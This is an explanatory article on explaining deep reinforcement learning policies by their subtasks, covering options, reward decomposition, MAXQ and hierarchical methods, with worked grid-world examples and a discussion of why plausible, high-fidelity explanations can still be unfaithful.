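# Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies by Their Subtasks, and the Limits of Post-Hoc Explanation

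## What does it mean to explain a policy by its subtasks?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program that acts in an environment, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule that maps its observations to actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network that picks one action at a time, such as a step to the left or a small turn of a robot's joint. People usually describe behaviour in larger pieces, such as fetching a key and then opening a door. Explaining a policy by its subtasks means describing it in the same way, by dividing its actions into stretches that each have a purpose and an end, and accounting for each action by the stretch it belongs to.

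To explain a policy by its subtasks, engineers can build the subtasks into it. Researchers can also infer them from a trained policy's behaviour, look for them inside its network, or have the policy state them in words. In every case, researchers still have to check whether the subtasks have anything to do with the computation that chose the actions, because an explanation can fit the behaviour closely and still be wrong about the computation.

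### States, rewards and values

In a small grid world, an agent starts in the bottom left corner of a room three squares wide and five high. A key lies in the top left corner, four steps up, and the agent picks it up by stepping onto it. A locked door stands at the top of the right-hand wall, so the agent takes two steps to the right and uses one "open" action to unlock it. Behind the door, a narrow corridor leads to the exit, five steps away (right, right, down, down, down). The whole task takes twelve actions. Researchers train agents in similar environments, such as the Farama Foundation's *Door Key*, where the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a green square. According to its documentation, this is hard to solve with classical algorithms because reward is sparse.

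The usual formal description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. It has states, which here record the agent's square, whether it holds the key and whether the door is open. It also has actions, a rule for which state follows each action, and a reward, which here is 1 for reaching the exit and 0 for everything else. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The agent learns to maximise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on. With γ = 0.9, reaching the exit on the twelfth action is worth 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31, at the start.

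That figure is the value of the starting state under a policy that takes the shortest route. A value function gives such an estimate for every state. Once the agent has the key, eight actions remain and the value is 0.9⁷, about 0.48; once the door is open, it is 0.9⁴, about 0.66. The Q-value of an action in a state is the discounted reward to expect if the agent takes that action now and follows the policy afterwards. In the starting corner, "up" has a Q-value of 0.31. "Right" has a Q-value of 0.25, because the detour adds two steps. An agent that knows the best achievable Q-values needs nothing else to act well, since it can take the action with the highest one. But the Q-values don't show that the key is the reason "up" is better than "right".

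This grid has fewer than a hundred states, so a table could hold a Q-value for every action in each of them. No table could do that for camera images or the positions of a robot's joints. A deep network replaces the table with a function that has adjustable parameters and returns an answer even for states the agent has never visited. In a deep Q-network, training adjusts the parameters so that the Q-value of an action moves closer to the reward received plus the discounted best Q-value in the next state. Other methods train a network to output the action probabilities directly. These networks are harder to interpret than a table. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* that tracking and explaining every parameter of such a network is intractable, so even experts cannot see which features of the environment it uses or why the agent chose a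 given action.

### Subtasks, subgoals and options

A subtask is a stretch of behaviour within a larger task, with its own purpose and end condition. Its subgoal is the state or condition that ends it. For example, "fetch the key" is a subtask, and holding the key is its subgoal.

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the option, which is the standard way to make this exact. An option has three components: an initiation set I, the states in which it may start; a policy π, which selects actions while it runs; and a termination condition β, which gives the probability that it stops in each state. The paper's example is an option for opening a door. It may start only where there is a door, its policy reaches for the knob, grasps it and turns it, and it ends when the door is open. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls options the most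 widely used formalism for actions that extend over time. The grid world divides into three options.

| Option | May start when | Policy | Stops when | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch the key | the agent has no key | move toward the key | the agent holds the key | up, up, up, up |
| Open the door | the agent holds the key and the door is shut | move to the door and open it | the door is open | right, right, open |
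| Walk to the exit | the door is open | move toward the exit | the agent stands on the exit | right, right, down, down, down |

A hierarchical policy works on two levels. The high level picks one of the options available in the current state. The low level, which is the option's own policy, then chooses actions one by one. After each action, the option either stops, with the probability given by β, or continues. When it stops, the high level picks again. In the grid world, the high level makes three choices and the low level makes twelve. A flat policy has no such levels because it was trained to pick actions directly. Other hierarchical schemes, such as MAXQ, divide the task similarly.

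Two details of the definition matter for explanation. First, an option need not end in success. Sutton and colleagues allow it to time out, or to stop because something unexpected has happened, so an option may have no meaningful subgoal. Second, an agent's action can depend on its memory of which option it is following, as well as on the current state. Suppose the room held two keys and the high level chose between them at random. An agent standing halfway between the keys might step left or right depending on which option was already in progress, so explaining that step requires knowing which option is running.

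### Twelve actions or three subtasks

We can describe the same episode as a list of actions (up, up, up, up, right, right, open, right, right, down, down, down) or as three subtasks: the agent fetched the key, opened the door and walked to the exit. The subtask description is shorter, but its main advantage is that it also implies what the agent would do in other situations. It implies that if the key had been in another corner, the agent would have gone there first, and that if the agent had started with the key, it would have gone straight to the door. The list of actions has no such implications, so it can be wrong only about what happened in the episode. The subtask description can be wrong about the agent even when it fits the episode.

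People readily accept the shorter account because they plan this way themselves. In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, Correa, Ho and colleagues (2023) proposed that people split a task so that planning takes less computation while they still do the task well. They analysed 11,117 graph-based planning problems, found that their theory justified several existing rules of thumb for how tasks break into parts, and ran a behavioural study with 806 participants. Earlier experiments reviewed in *Learning to Decompose* found that people plan on several levels and show consistent preferences among subgoals. This is a good reason to explain policies by their subtasks, but it also calls for caution because an observer with this habit will tend to see subtasks in an agent's behaviour whether or not the policy contains any.

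Baier, Keane and colleagues, in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview from the 2026 AAAI conference, point out that much early work in explainable AI dealt with classifiers, which make a single decision about a single input. Feature attribution, for example, explains why a classifier labelled a photograph "cat" by identifying which pixels mattered. Researchers have also applied it to policy networks, where it can reveal which parts of the observation influenced an action. It does not show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective, or how the agent will deal with the action's consequences. When the agent in the grid world steps up, attribution might highlight the square above it, but would not show that the agent is on its way to a key it needs for a door five actions later. Baier and colleagues also describe problems that classifiers do not raise, since an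 agent may change its plan halfway, and someone must decide when to offer an explanation as well as what to put in it.

A one-step explanation covers a single action in a single state, such as "It moved up because up had the higher Q-value." An explanation of a whole policy describes how the agent behaves in general. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) pooled three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and sorted the papers by what each method aims to explain. It counted 105 papers on single actions and 192 on whole policies, but only 11 on trajectories, meaning the course of one particular episode.

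Rachum and colleagues consider single actions too narrow to be the target of an explanation and whole policies too broad. In their first example, a music recommender works well except that it answers 10% of queries with the same song. The song is a reasonable choice each time, so no single recommendation needs explaining. In their second, a warehouse robot stacks boxes perfectly well but drives dangerously close to people, and an explanation of its whole policy would make that problem hard to find among everything else the robot does. They propose explaining behaviours instead, and define a behaviour by any function that assigns a policy a number for how strongly it shows a given pattern. In the grid world, this function could be the average probability that the agent moves toward the key in states where it has no key.

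Subtasks are at about this middle level, but they also have an endpoint and a purpose. The purpose is harder to establish. A high score on the measure just described would show that the agent reliably approaches the key, but not whether the key has any influence on that behavior.

### Built in or added afterwards

Some explanations come from a part of the policy that its designers made readable. If the agent in the grid world has a hierarchical policy with named options, anyone can look up which option is active at step three and find "fetch the key". Much of the literature calls this explanation by design "intrinsic". A post-hoc explanation comes after training and concerns a policy that nobody designed to be readable. *TREX* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a deep network is chosen for its performance on the task and a separate method then interprets it. One such method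 trains a simpler model, such as a decision tree, to copy the network's actions, and people read this surrogate policy instead of the network.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" should face the same tests as a post-hoc method. Their example is attention, a component of many networks that weights the parts of the input. Researchers had treated the weights as a built-in explanation until several studies cast doubt on whether they reflect how the network reaches its output. Although the paper is about language processing, its warning also applies to options. The log of a hierarchical policy correctly shows that the module named "fetch the key" is running at step three, but the name came from an engineer or from the reward used in training, and the module may compute something else.

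### Plausible, accurate and faithful

Calling an explanation good might mean three separate things. Plausibility is how convincing people find it. Fidelity is how often it predicts what the policy does. Faithfulness is how well it matches the computation that produced the behaviour.

Suppose the key was always in the top left corner during training, and the agent learned to follow the wall on its left. From the starting corner, this rule takes it up the wall to the key. An observer explains that the agent is going for the key. This is highly plausible, because there is a key, the agent needs it, and the agent walks straight to it and picks it up. Baier and colleagues note that people more readily see agency in systems that act over time than in other AI systems, which makes such an explanation even easier to believe.

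The explanation also has perfect fidelity. *ReShap* (2026), which explains policies through surrogates, measures fidelity as the percentage of states in which the surrogate and the original policy output the same action. On the way to the key, "it is going for the key" predicts "up" four times, and the agent goes up four times, so the explanation scores 100%. If the agent also opens any door it comes up against, wall-following reproduces the other eight actions, which take the agent along the top wall to the door, through it, and down the corridor to the exit. The full explanation in three subtasks would therefore score 100% over the whole episode.

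Yet the explanation is unfaithful, because the agent doesn't use the key's position to choose its moves. We can show this with an intervention, a deliberate change to the environment, by moving the key to the bottom right corner, two steps from the start. An agent going for the key would turn right, but this one climbs the left wall as before, reaches the door without the key and cannot open it. The explanation scores zero on these four upward steps, since "up" is never on a shortest path to the new corner. Its fidelity falls to 50% when these steps are pooled with the four original ones. A fidelity score therefore depends heavily on which states are averaged, and states from ordinary episodes may never distinguish between the two accounts. This matters in practice because someone who believed the explanation would have expected the agent to cope with the moved key.

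High fidelity is evidence of faithfulness only under the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg find this assumption in much of the literature. It can at least be argued for when the predictions cover every possible input, but the wall-follower is a counterexample when they cover only the inputs that someone tested. Low fidelity is more informative, because an explanation that keeps predicting the wrong action cannot accurately describe what the policy computes.

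Plausibility is even weaker evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement should have no part in evaluating faithfulness, because anyone who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. In their view, an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst outcome. They give the example of a judge who reads a system's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation unrelated to how the system made the prediction. Because any explanation short enough to be useful leaves something out, they expect strict faithfulness to remain unattainable and prefer to measure how faithful an explanation is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that faithfulness in language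 models is currently measured with proxies that rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of it.

### How much research concerns subtasks

Subtasks are a natural unit of explanation, but the literature on them is small. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October, reviews more than 250 papers from the years up to 2024 and counts 238 of them as directly within the field. It lists 20 works on hierarchical policies, but only 12 of these, about 5% of the 238, aim to make the policy interpretable. The other eight aim to improve performance or generalisation and are included because their structure looks useful for explanation. The survey also lists 13 methods that explain a sequence of actions rather than one action or the whole policy, and 32 works that produce saliency maps,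 which are heat maps marking the parts of an image that mattered for a single action.

These counts somewhat understate the interest in subtasks. Saulières does not try to cover hierarchical reinforcement learning as such, and the survey spreads related work across different categories. A method that summarises a policy as an ordered set of landmarks for the agent to reach appears under "critical states", and one that groups an agent's possible futures into subgoals appears under the expected outcomes of an action. Explanations by subtasks are still a small part of the field, and they are poorly compared with other methods. Only 55 of all 238 works compare their explanations with those of another method for reinforcement learning.

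## What does an explanation of a single action leave out?

In the grid world, the Q-values were higher for "up" than for "right", but they didn't show that the key was the reason. Reward decomposition adds information by splitting the reward into named parts and giving each action a separate value for each part. An engineer can then see which part made one action better than another. Unlike a saliency map, these values take future rewards into account, so reward decomposition is a fair test of how much a one-step explanation can contain.

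### How reward decomposition works

Russell and Zimdars (2003), in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built an agent out of simpler subagents, each with its own reward function. Every subagent supplies a Q-value for each possible action, and a central arbitrator takes the action with the highest sum. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, turned this design into a method of explanation. Their algorithm, decomposed reward Q-learning (drQ), has four steps:

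1. The designer splits the reward into components with meaningful names, which add up to the original reward.
2. The agent learns one Q-function, Q_c, for each component c. Q_c(s, a) is the discounted amount of reward c to expect after taking action a in state s and following the whole policy from then on.
3. To act, the agent adds up the component values of each action and takes the action with the highest sum.
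4. After the action, the agent finds the action a⁺ with the highest summed value in the next state s′. It then moves every Q_c(s, a) toward r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺), where r_c is the reward it has just received for component c.

Suppose an agent stands at a fork, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. On the left, the exit is three actions away, and the second action lands the agent in a puddle. On the right, the exit is six actions away and the floor is dry. The agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching the exit, −1 for the energy each action uses, and −4 for landing in the puddle. For "left", the exit component is 10 × 0.9² = 8.1, the energy component is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) ≈ −2.7, and the puddle component is −4 × 0.9 = −3.6.

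| | Exit | Energy | Puddle | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 8.1 | −2.7 | −3.6 | 1.8 |
| Right | 5.9 | −4.7 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Left minus right | +2.2 | +2.0 | −3.6 | +0.6 |

The fourth step matters most. In an earlier method, the hybrid reward architecture (HRA), each component's value estimate moves toward r_c plus the discounted value of the next action that is best for that component alone. At the fork, the puddle component then gives "left" a value of 0, since a policy that only avoided puddles would turn round after one step. The exit component still gives "left" 8.1, a value that requires walking through the puddle. All the components together sum to 5.4, which no route could earn. One step into the left corridor, going on is worth 9 − 1.9 − 4 = 3.1, while turning back is worth 7.3 − 3.4 + 0 = 3.9. So the agent turns back, but "left" again has the highest sum at the fork, and it walks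 back and forth forever.

Juozapaitis and colleagues saw a similar failure in Cliffworld, a small grid with cliffs, gold, a monster and treasure. One step from the treasure, the HRA agent kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode, so the gold component gave a higher value to every action that left the gold within reach. Russell and Zimdars had warned that subagents that run Q-learning on their own rewards produce poor behaviour overall. They proposed Sarsa, which learns the value of the policy the agent follows during training. But that policy includes random exploratory actions, so the values are not quite right for the policy the agent follows after training.

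Juozapaitis and colleagues proved that when drQ stores its Q-values in a table, every component value converges to its correct value under the optimal policy. The proof does not extend to their neural network version, although its component values came very close to the true ones in Cliffworld. *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* (2026), a survey, still uses drQ as its main example of reward decomposition. Engineers also learn separate Q-functions for purposes other than explanation. *SLAC* (2025) uses them to train real robots, so that each reward term adjusts only the parts of an action that can affect it.

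### Comparing two actions

The bottom row of the table is a reward difference explanation (RDX), a term from Juozapaitis and colleagues. For actions a₁ and a₂ in state s, an RDX lists Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂) for every component c. "Left" gains 2.2 from the earlier exit and 2.0 from saving energy, but loses 3.6 to the puddle.

Three bars are easy to read, but some reward functions have more than ten components. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) shortens the list. Its positive half is the smallest set of advantages that adds up to more than d, the total of all the disadvantages of a₁. Its negative half shows why none of those advantages can be dropped. If v is the sum of the chosen advantages without the smallest one, the negative half is the smallest set of disadvantages that adds up to more than v.

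At the fork, d is 3.6. Neither advantage exceeds that alone, so the positive half needs both exit and energy. Without energy, v is 2.2, which the puddle's 3.6 exceeds, so the negative half includes the puddle. The MSX therefore contains all three components and is no shorter than the full list. If the puddle's penalty were 2 instead of 4, d would be 1.8 and the exit alone would outweigh it. The explanation would then omit energy and become "left, because the exit is closer, despite the puddle".

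Such comparisons can be very useful to engineers. In Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, Juozapaitis and colleagues found that the agent's decisions depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, small extra rewards that guide learning. Here the agent earned them for low speed and closeness to the pad. The penalty for crashing had hardly any effect, even just above the ground. Unlike many explanations, an RDX also gives an exact account of the comparison behind an action, because the agent chooses by summing the same values that the RDX compares.

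But they don't show where the agent is going. The exit value of 8.1 comes from a reward of 10 on the third action, but a reward of 9 on the second would give the same value. Septon, Amitai and Amir, in *Explaining Agent Preferences & Behavior*, make the same criticism of reward decomposition, which puts numbers on the alternatives without showing their outcomes. The fork is easy to interpret only because we already know both routes.

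### Two targets and an obstacle

Rietz, Magg and colleagues (2022), in *Hierarchical goals contextualize local reward decomposition explanations*, studied this gap in a simulated arena 12 metres square. The agent moves north, south, east or west in steps of 25 centimetres. It must visit one target on the left and one on the right, in either order. An obstacle matters mainly on the way to the left target. At each step, the navigation component of the reward is −10 minus the distance to each unvisited target. The obstacle component is a penalty that grows as the agent nears the obstacle.

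They trained a flat agent with drQ until it succeeded every time, then placed it exactly halfway between the targets with neither visited. "East" had a marginally higher value than "west", and the obstacle component was close to zero. These values fit two readings. The agent may carry on to the right-hand target, where the obstacle is irrelevant, or it may take one step away from the obstacle and then head left, in which case someone watching might want to intervene.

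Rietz and colleagues then edited one variable in the agent's state so that the right-hand target counted as visited. The agent stayed in the same place, but the obstacle values became noticeably larger and "south" became the best action. So the one-step explanation had depended on where the agent still had to go. Even an observer who knew that only the left target remained could not tell from the values why "south" was better than "north" or "west".

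The second agent has two levels. The high level picks a subgoal from an 11 by 11 grid of points in the arena, and the low level receives that point as an extra input and drives to it. The low level's navigation component now depends on the distance to the subgoal, while its obstacle component is unchanged. Anyone interpreting a step can look up the current subgoal.

Rietz and colleagues compared two states that differed only in the subgoal. When the obstacle stood between the agent and the subgoal, "south" had the highest value. It brought the agent no closer to the subgoal, but it avoided the larger penalties near the obstacle. When the subgoal lay elsewhere, "east" had the highest value. "South" was still better on the obstacle component, but its disadvantage on navigation was larger. Since only the subgoal differed, the change in values shows that the subgoal is part of the computation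 and not just a label on the behaviour.

The obstacle value of "east" was about ten times larger under the first subgoal than under the second, even though the step ends in the same place and incurs the same immediate penalty both times. The whole difference comes from the route that the low level will take next, because a Q-value also includes everything that follows the step. As a hypothetical example, if the step's penalty is 0.1 and the route afterwards adds nothing under one subgoal and 0.9 under the other, the two values are −0.1 and −1.0. A reader who doesn't know the subgoal can't account for the difference.

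The evidence is thin. Rietz and colleagues designed the hierarchy and the reward components by hand, and they compared only a few states, qualitatively. They ran no user study and call one the most important future work. The subgoals are also short-range. Training steers the high level toward points that the low level can reach within ten steps, or 2.5 metres, so a subgoal to the east does not guarantee that the agent will visit the right-hand target first. The two-level agent is also a different agent from the flat one and was trained on a different navigation reward, so its subgoals explain only its own steps, and the flat agent's step to the east remains ambiguous.

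### Learned values as evidence

Rietz and colleagues also criticise value-based explanations, including their own, because a value depends on the agent's future policy, which the reader of a chart does not know. Suppose the obstacle lies straight ahead and its value component is close to zero. The agent may not have learned that the obstacle brings a penalty, or it may have learned to avoid the obstacle so well that it expects none. Choosing between these interpretations requires an assumption about the policy, for instance that it is optimal. Even then, the optimal values are unknown, so it is hard to judge whether the charted values are right.

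Rietz and colleagues had a second reason for doubt: in their own training runs, the low level's obstacle values, which they tracked in six states, kept changing drastically long after the agent's success rate had come close to 100%. This can happen because good behaviour depends only on which action has the highest value, and the values can change a lot while the same action stays highest. They could have stopped training at any point in this period and had an equally successful agent, but some of those agents would have produced very unexpected explanations.

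Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured how often an agent's highest-valued action changes while it learns to play Atari games. In a typical run of a deep Q-network, a single update changed that action in about 10% of states, and still in around 5% late in training, when performance had stopped changing. They asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10% change would take, and the median guess was 1,000. Most of the switches were between actions with different effects. An agent's values stay fixed once training has stopped, so its explanations will not change from day to day. But a copy saved one update earlier could choose differently in many states, and would then need a different explanation.

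Learned values can also be wrong when the policy is fixed. *Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (2025) studied a pole-balancing task. The true Q-values jumped sharply between neighbouring pole angles, even though the simulation was deterministic. A network trained on those values learned roughly their average, which was too high for some angles and too low for others.

I think component values can still be useful, because we can check them. In *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022) compared each component's predicted value with the reward the agent went on to collect. In Lunar Lander, the crash component can never be positive, yet its predicted value drifted above and below zero after the agent had learned to land. Constraining its sign made the predictions easier to interpret and did not affect policy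 learning. The landing component's predictions were wrong near the end of each episode, because the simulator waits many steps after touchdown before giving the reward, and the agent's observations do not change during the wait. Both errors would have been much harder to find from a single summed value.

MacGlashan and colleagues caution that a component can have a large value but hardly influence the choice if its value is nearly the same for every action. They therefore measure a component's influence by how far the agent's preferred action would shift if that component were removed. An RDX partly deals with this problem because equal values cancel in the subtraction.

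### Is a subgoal strictly necessary?

Rietz and colleagues conclude that hierarchical goals, "or other context-like mechanisms", are strictly necessary for one-step explanations when an environment has several different optimal policies. This seems to me the wrong condition. The fork has only one optimal route, yet the reader still can't identify it from the table of values. Their arena may not contain an exact tie either, since an agent that visits the left target first may have to deal with the obstacle both on the way there and on the way back. The explanation is ambiguous because the reader doesn't know what the agent will do later, which can happen even with a single best policy if the reader can't work it out. This ambiguity disappears when the agent's purpose is obvious, as in balancing a pole.

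The case that an explanation needs some information about the future is much stronger, but that information need not come from a hierarchy. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) split a value by time into O₀ + γO₁ + γ²O₂ + …, where O_h is the expected outcome h steps from now. They train a separate predictor for each term. An outcome can be a reward component or the probability of an event.

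They tested this on a simulated taxi with a flat policy. Each move uses one unit of fuel, even the one in ten that fails because of traffic. With 10 units in the tank, the predictor showed the taxi most likely picking up its passenger at steps 4–5 and dropping them off at steps 9–10. With 9 units, it showed a visit to the gas station somewhere in steps 4–12 and the pickup from step 18 onward. These predictions are close to a list of subtasks, although the policy was built without any.

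Rietz and colleagues object to simply running the agent to see what it does, because in a dangerous setting people need to know before it acts. The predictor also avoids this problem by giving its forecast in advance, and it needs no simulator. Its average errors were tiny, but the largest error in a predicted probability averaged 0.28 for the actions the policy chose and 0.78 for the alternatives, over ten training runs. The designers also had to decide which events to predict, so this method depends on hand-made categories too.

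In the two-level agent, the subgoal is an input to the network that picks the action, and changing it changes the action. The taxi's policy never uses the forecast, so the forecast offers fidelity but no guarantee of faithfulness. However, the forecast works for policies that already exist.

Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *TalkToAgent*, make the same trade-off using a simulator. A language model rewrites the reward function's code to return separate components. The simulator then runs the trained policy forward and records each component over time, without retraining the policy. In a system of four connected water tanks, the records showed that the policy first corrected the level in one tank and then in two together. Because the figures come from running the policy, this method avoids relying on unstable learned values. However, their accuracy depends on the simulator, and Kim and colleagues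 evaluated the explanations qualitatively.

In *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-level Robotic Explanations*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) made each action large enough to be a subtask. Their simulated robot arm chooses a point in a camera image and picks up whatever is there, so an action such as "pick up the blue cube" already names its subgoal. One set of values scores the object's colour and another scores its shape. The arm chose correctly about 91% of the time, against 88% for ordinary Q-learning, so the decomposition did not reduce its accuracy.

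Lu and colleagues argue that their one-step explanations avoid the ambiguity because every action has a clear goal. This is true of the object the arm is about to pick up. But they concede that when several objects have identical properties, the explanation cannot account for the choice between them. They also ran no user study. The values also include expected future rewards. In one of their examples, the shape value is 0.516 for the blue cube that the arm chooses and 0.745 for a red cube, although picking up any cube earns the same shape reward. The gap could reflect a risk of dropping one of them, rewards from later picks or an error in the network, and we can't tell which from the explanation.

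## How does a policy built from subtasks explain itself?

A hierarchical policy has to choose a subtask before it can act, so running it produces a log of choices that serves as an explanation. The log's usefulness to a reader depends on whether each subtask's name fits what the low level does, which the design alone doesn't guarantee.

### How control passes between the levels

Two-level control is older than deep learning. The 1996 survey *Reinforcement Learning* describes "gated behaviors", in which a gating function selects one of several behaviours based on the state. Maes and Brooks fixed the behaviours in advance and had the system learn the gating function, while Mahadevan and Connell fixed the gating function and had the system learn the behaviours.

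Dietterich (2000) described the full procedure in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*. MAXQ treats subtasks like subroutines in a computer program and keeps the active ones on a stack, a list that grows and shrinks at one end. In the grid world, "fetch the key" would stay on the stack for the first four steps. Once the agent holds the key, that subtask comes off the stack and the high level adds "open the door".

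The stack explains the current action, and the log of past picks explains the episode. Dietterich's own example has more levels. A taxi in a 5 by 5 grid must collect a passenger from one of four marked squares and deliver them to another. When the taxi moves north, the stack might hold four entries: the whole task, "get the passenger", "navigate to red" and "north". Each entry after the first was called by the one before it, so a reader can trace the reasons from the single move up to the whole task.

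### Splitting a value by subtask

MAXQ also divides the value of an action along the same lines. Reward decomposition splits a value by kind of reward, such as energy or puddles. MAXQ splits it by stage of the task:

Q(i, s, a) = V(a, s) + C(i, s, a)

Here i is the current subtask, s is the state, and a is a single action or smaller subtask that i can call. V(a, s) is the expected reward while a runs. C(i, s, a), the completion function, is the expected reward from the end of a until the end of i.

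Suppose every action in the grid world now costs 1, with no discounting and no reward at the exit. The whole task takes twelve actions, so the starting state is worth −12. We can build that number from the bottom of the stack upwards. The step "up" has V = −1. After it, the agent needs three more steps to reach the key, so C(fetch the key, s, up) = −3 and the whole subtask is worth −4. After the key come three actions to open the door and five to reach the exit, so C(whole task, s, fetch the key) = −8. Together:

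−12 = −1 (this step) − 3 (the rest of this subtask) − 8 (the rest of the task)

The split changes as the episode goes on.

| Action | Subtask | This step | Rest of the subtask | Rest of the task | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (up) | Fetch the key | −1 | −3 | −8 | −12 |
| 4th (up) | Fetch the key | −1 | 0 | −8 | −9 |
| 6th (right) | Open the door | −1 | −1 | −5 | −7 |
| 8th (right) | Walk to the exit | −1 | −4 | 0 | −5 |

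The split also shows why "up" is better than "right" in the starting corner. If the agent steps right first, it needs five more steps to reach the key instead of three, so the value of "right" splits into −1, −5 and −8, for a total of −14. The whole difference of 2 between the actions is in the middle number, so "right" is worse because it delays the key, which the undivided Q-values couldn't show.

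Dietterich proved that every policy that fits a given hierarchy has such a split, and that the parts add up exactly to the policy's value. The learning algorithm, MAXQ-Q, converges to the correct values for its final policy if it stores them in tables. A neural network that estimates C has no such guarantee, and its estimates can drift like the other learned values in the previous section.

### Which numbers influenced the choice

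MAXQ-Q does not always find the best policy, and this affects what we can explain with the numbers. It converges to a recursively optimal policy, in which each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask, given how the subtasks below it behave. This is a weaker standard than hierarchical optimality, which requires a policy to earn the most reward of all the policies that fit the hierarchy.

Dietterich shows the difference with two rooms joined by two doors. A robot starts in the left room, and the goal is in the right one. Every move earns a reward of −1. The goal is two moves from the upper door and six from the lower one. The subtask "exit the left room" ends at either door, and both count as equally good.

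Suppose the robot is two moves from the lower door and four from the upper door. The lower route takes 2 + 6 = 8 moves in total and the upper route takes 4 + 2 = 6. A hierarchically optimal policy therefore takes the upper door, whereas a recursively optimal one takes the lower door because it finishes the subtask sooner. The value of the recursively optimal policy's first step splits into −1 for the step itself, −1 for the rest of the subtask and −6 for the rest of the task. The −6 is a correct forecast, but it did not influence the step, because the low level chose using only the first two numbers. The rest of the task matters only when the high level chooses between subtasks.

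In the grid world, each subtask can end in only one place, so the two standards agree. But a recursively optimal agent still picks "up" over "right" without using the −8, so anyone who reads the split as a list of reasons for that choice should leave the −8 out.

Recursive optimality has an advantage for explanation, though, because each subtask has the same solution wherever it occurs. Its name therefore gives a reader all the context the low level uses. Under hierarchical optimality, a robot that is "exiting the left room" may walk past the nearer door for a reason outside the subtask. Dietterich's remedy for the lost reward also makes the label incomplete. The programmer can give the two doors extra values of −2 and −6 during training so that the robot chooses the upper door. The subtask is then "exit the left room, preferably by the upper door", but it is still labelled "exit the left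 room".

### Where the names come from

In MAXQ, a programmer writes the subtasks, their stopping conditions and the list of what each subtask may call. In later methods, a planner or a learning algorithm does some of this work.

In *SDRL*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2018) combined hand-written symbols with a planner and tested the result on the first room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The player has to climb down ladders to a key, worth 100 points, and carry it back to a door, worth 300. This takes more than 200 actions, and an ordinary deep Q-network often scores 0.

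A human expert first describes the room using six named locations and rules for moving between them. Each subtask is a pair of descriptions in these terms, and it can start when the first is true and ends when the second is true, as in "from the lower left ladder to the key". The planner strings subtasks together into a plan, and deep Q-networks learn to carry them out. A third component, the meta-controller, tracks each subtask's success rate over the last 100 attempts. If the rate is below 90%, the meta-controller gives the subtask a heavy penalty, and the planner searches for a better plan.

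Of the 13 possible subtasks, the system learned ten and used seven in its final plan. That plan reached the full 400 points after about 1.5 million samples, while an earlier hierarchical method still could not do so reliably after 2.5 million. A reader can see what the system tried and rejected, as well as what it does. For example, the agent learned to go to the door without the key, but the planner dropped this subtask because it contributed nothing to the best plan.

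All of this depends on a function that decides whether a symbol is true of the current screen. Lyu and colleagues wrote custom code to locate the player, the skull, the ladders and the platforms, and they assume that such code is generally available. They suggest detecting that the player has the key by checking whether its outline overlaps the key's. If that check is wrong, the log is wrong. They also proved that the final plan is the best one available if the meta-controller's learning converges. The proof covers the order of the subtasks but not how the networks carry them out.

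In *Hierarchical and Interpretable Skill Acquisition in Multi-task Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Xiong and Socher (2017) used words instead of logical symbols. Their agent moves coloured blocks in Minecraft. It learns four skills in stages (find, get, put and stack), each for six colours. A later stage can use an earlier skill only by sending it a two-word instruction such as "find blue", so a person reads the same words that the lower level receives. For "stack blue", the top level's plan was "get blue", "find blue", "put blue". At each step, however, a switch can bypass the instructions and choose an action such as "turn left" directly, so the words don't cover everything the agent does.

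In both systems, people supply the subtasks and the policy has to find a useful order. A reward machine also supplies the order. It is a small diagram of states that records progress through a task and gives the reward at the right point. For an agent that must bring coffee and mail to an office, the states are "nothing yet", "coffee only", "mail only", "both" and "delivered". The diagram is easy to read and shows that either item can come first, but it doesn't show which one the agent will fetch first from its current position.

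*Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Automatically Learning to Compose Subtasks* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2024) uses the subtask labels without the diagram. Its high-level policy chooses the next subtask based on the current state and the subtasks already completed. It picked coffee first from one starting point and mail first from another. The method learned faster than the methods it was compared with in seven of eight simulated environments. In the simplest one, a method that infers a reward machine did better.

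Their agent's explanation has three parts: what it has completed, which subtask it is pursuing now, and what it plans to do afterwards. Only the current subtask comes directly from the choice that led to the current action. The plan comes from a separate search through the sequences recorded during training, which returns the shortest one that led to a reward. The high level never uses this plan, so the agent may do something else.

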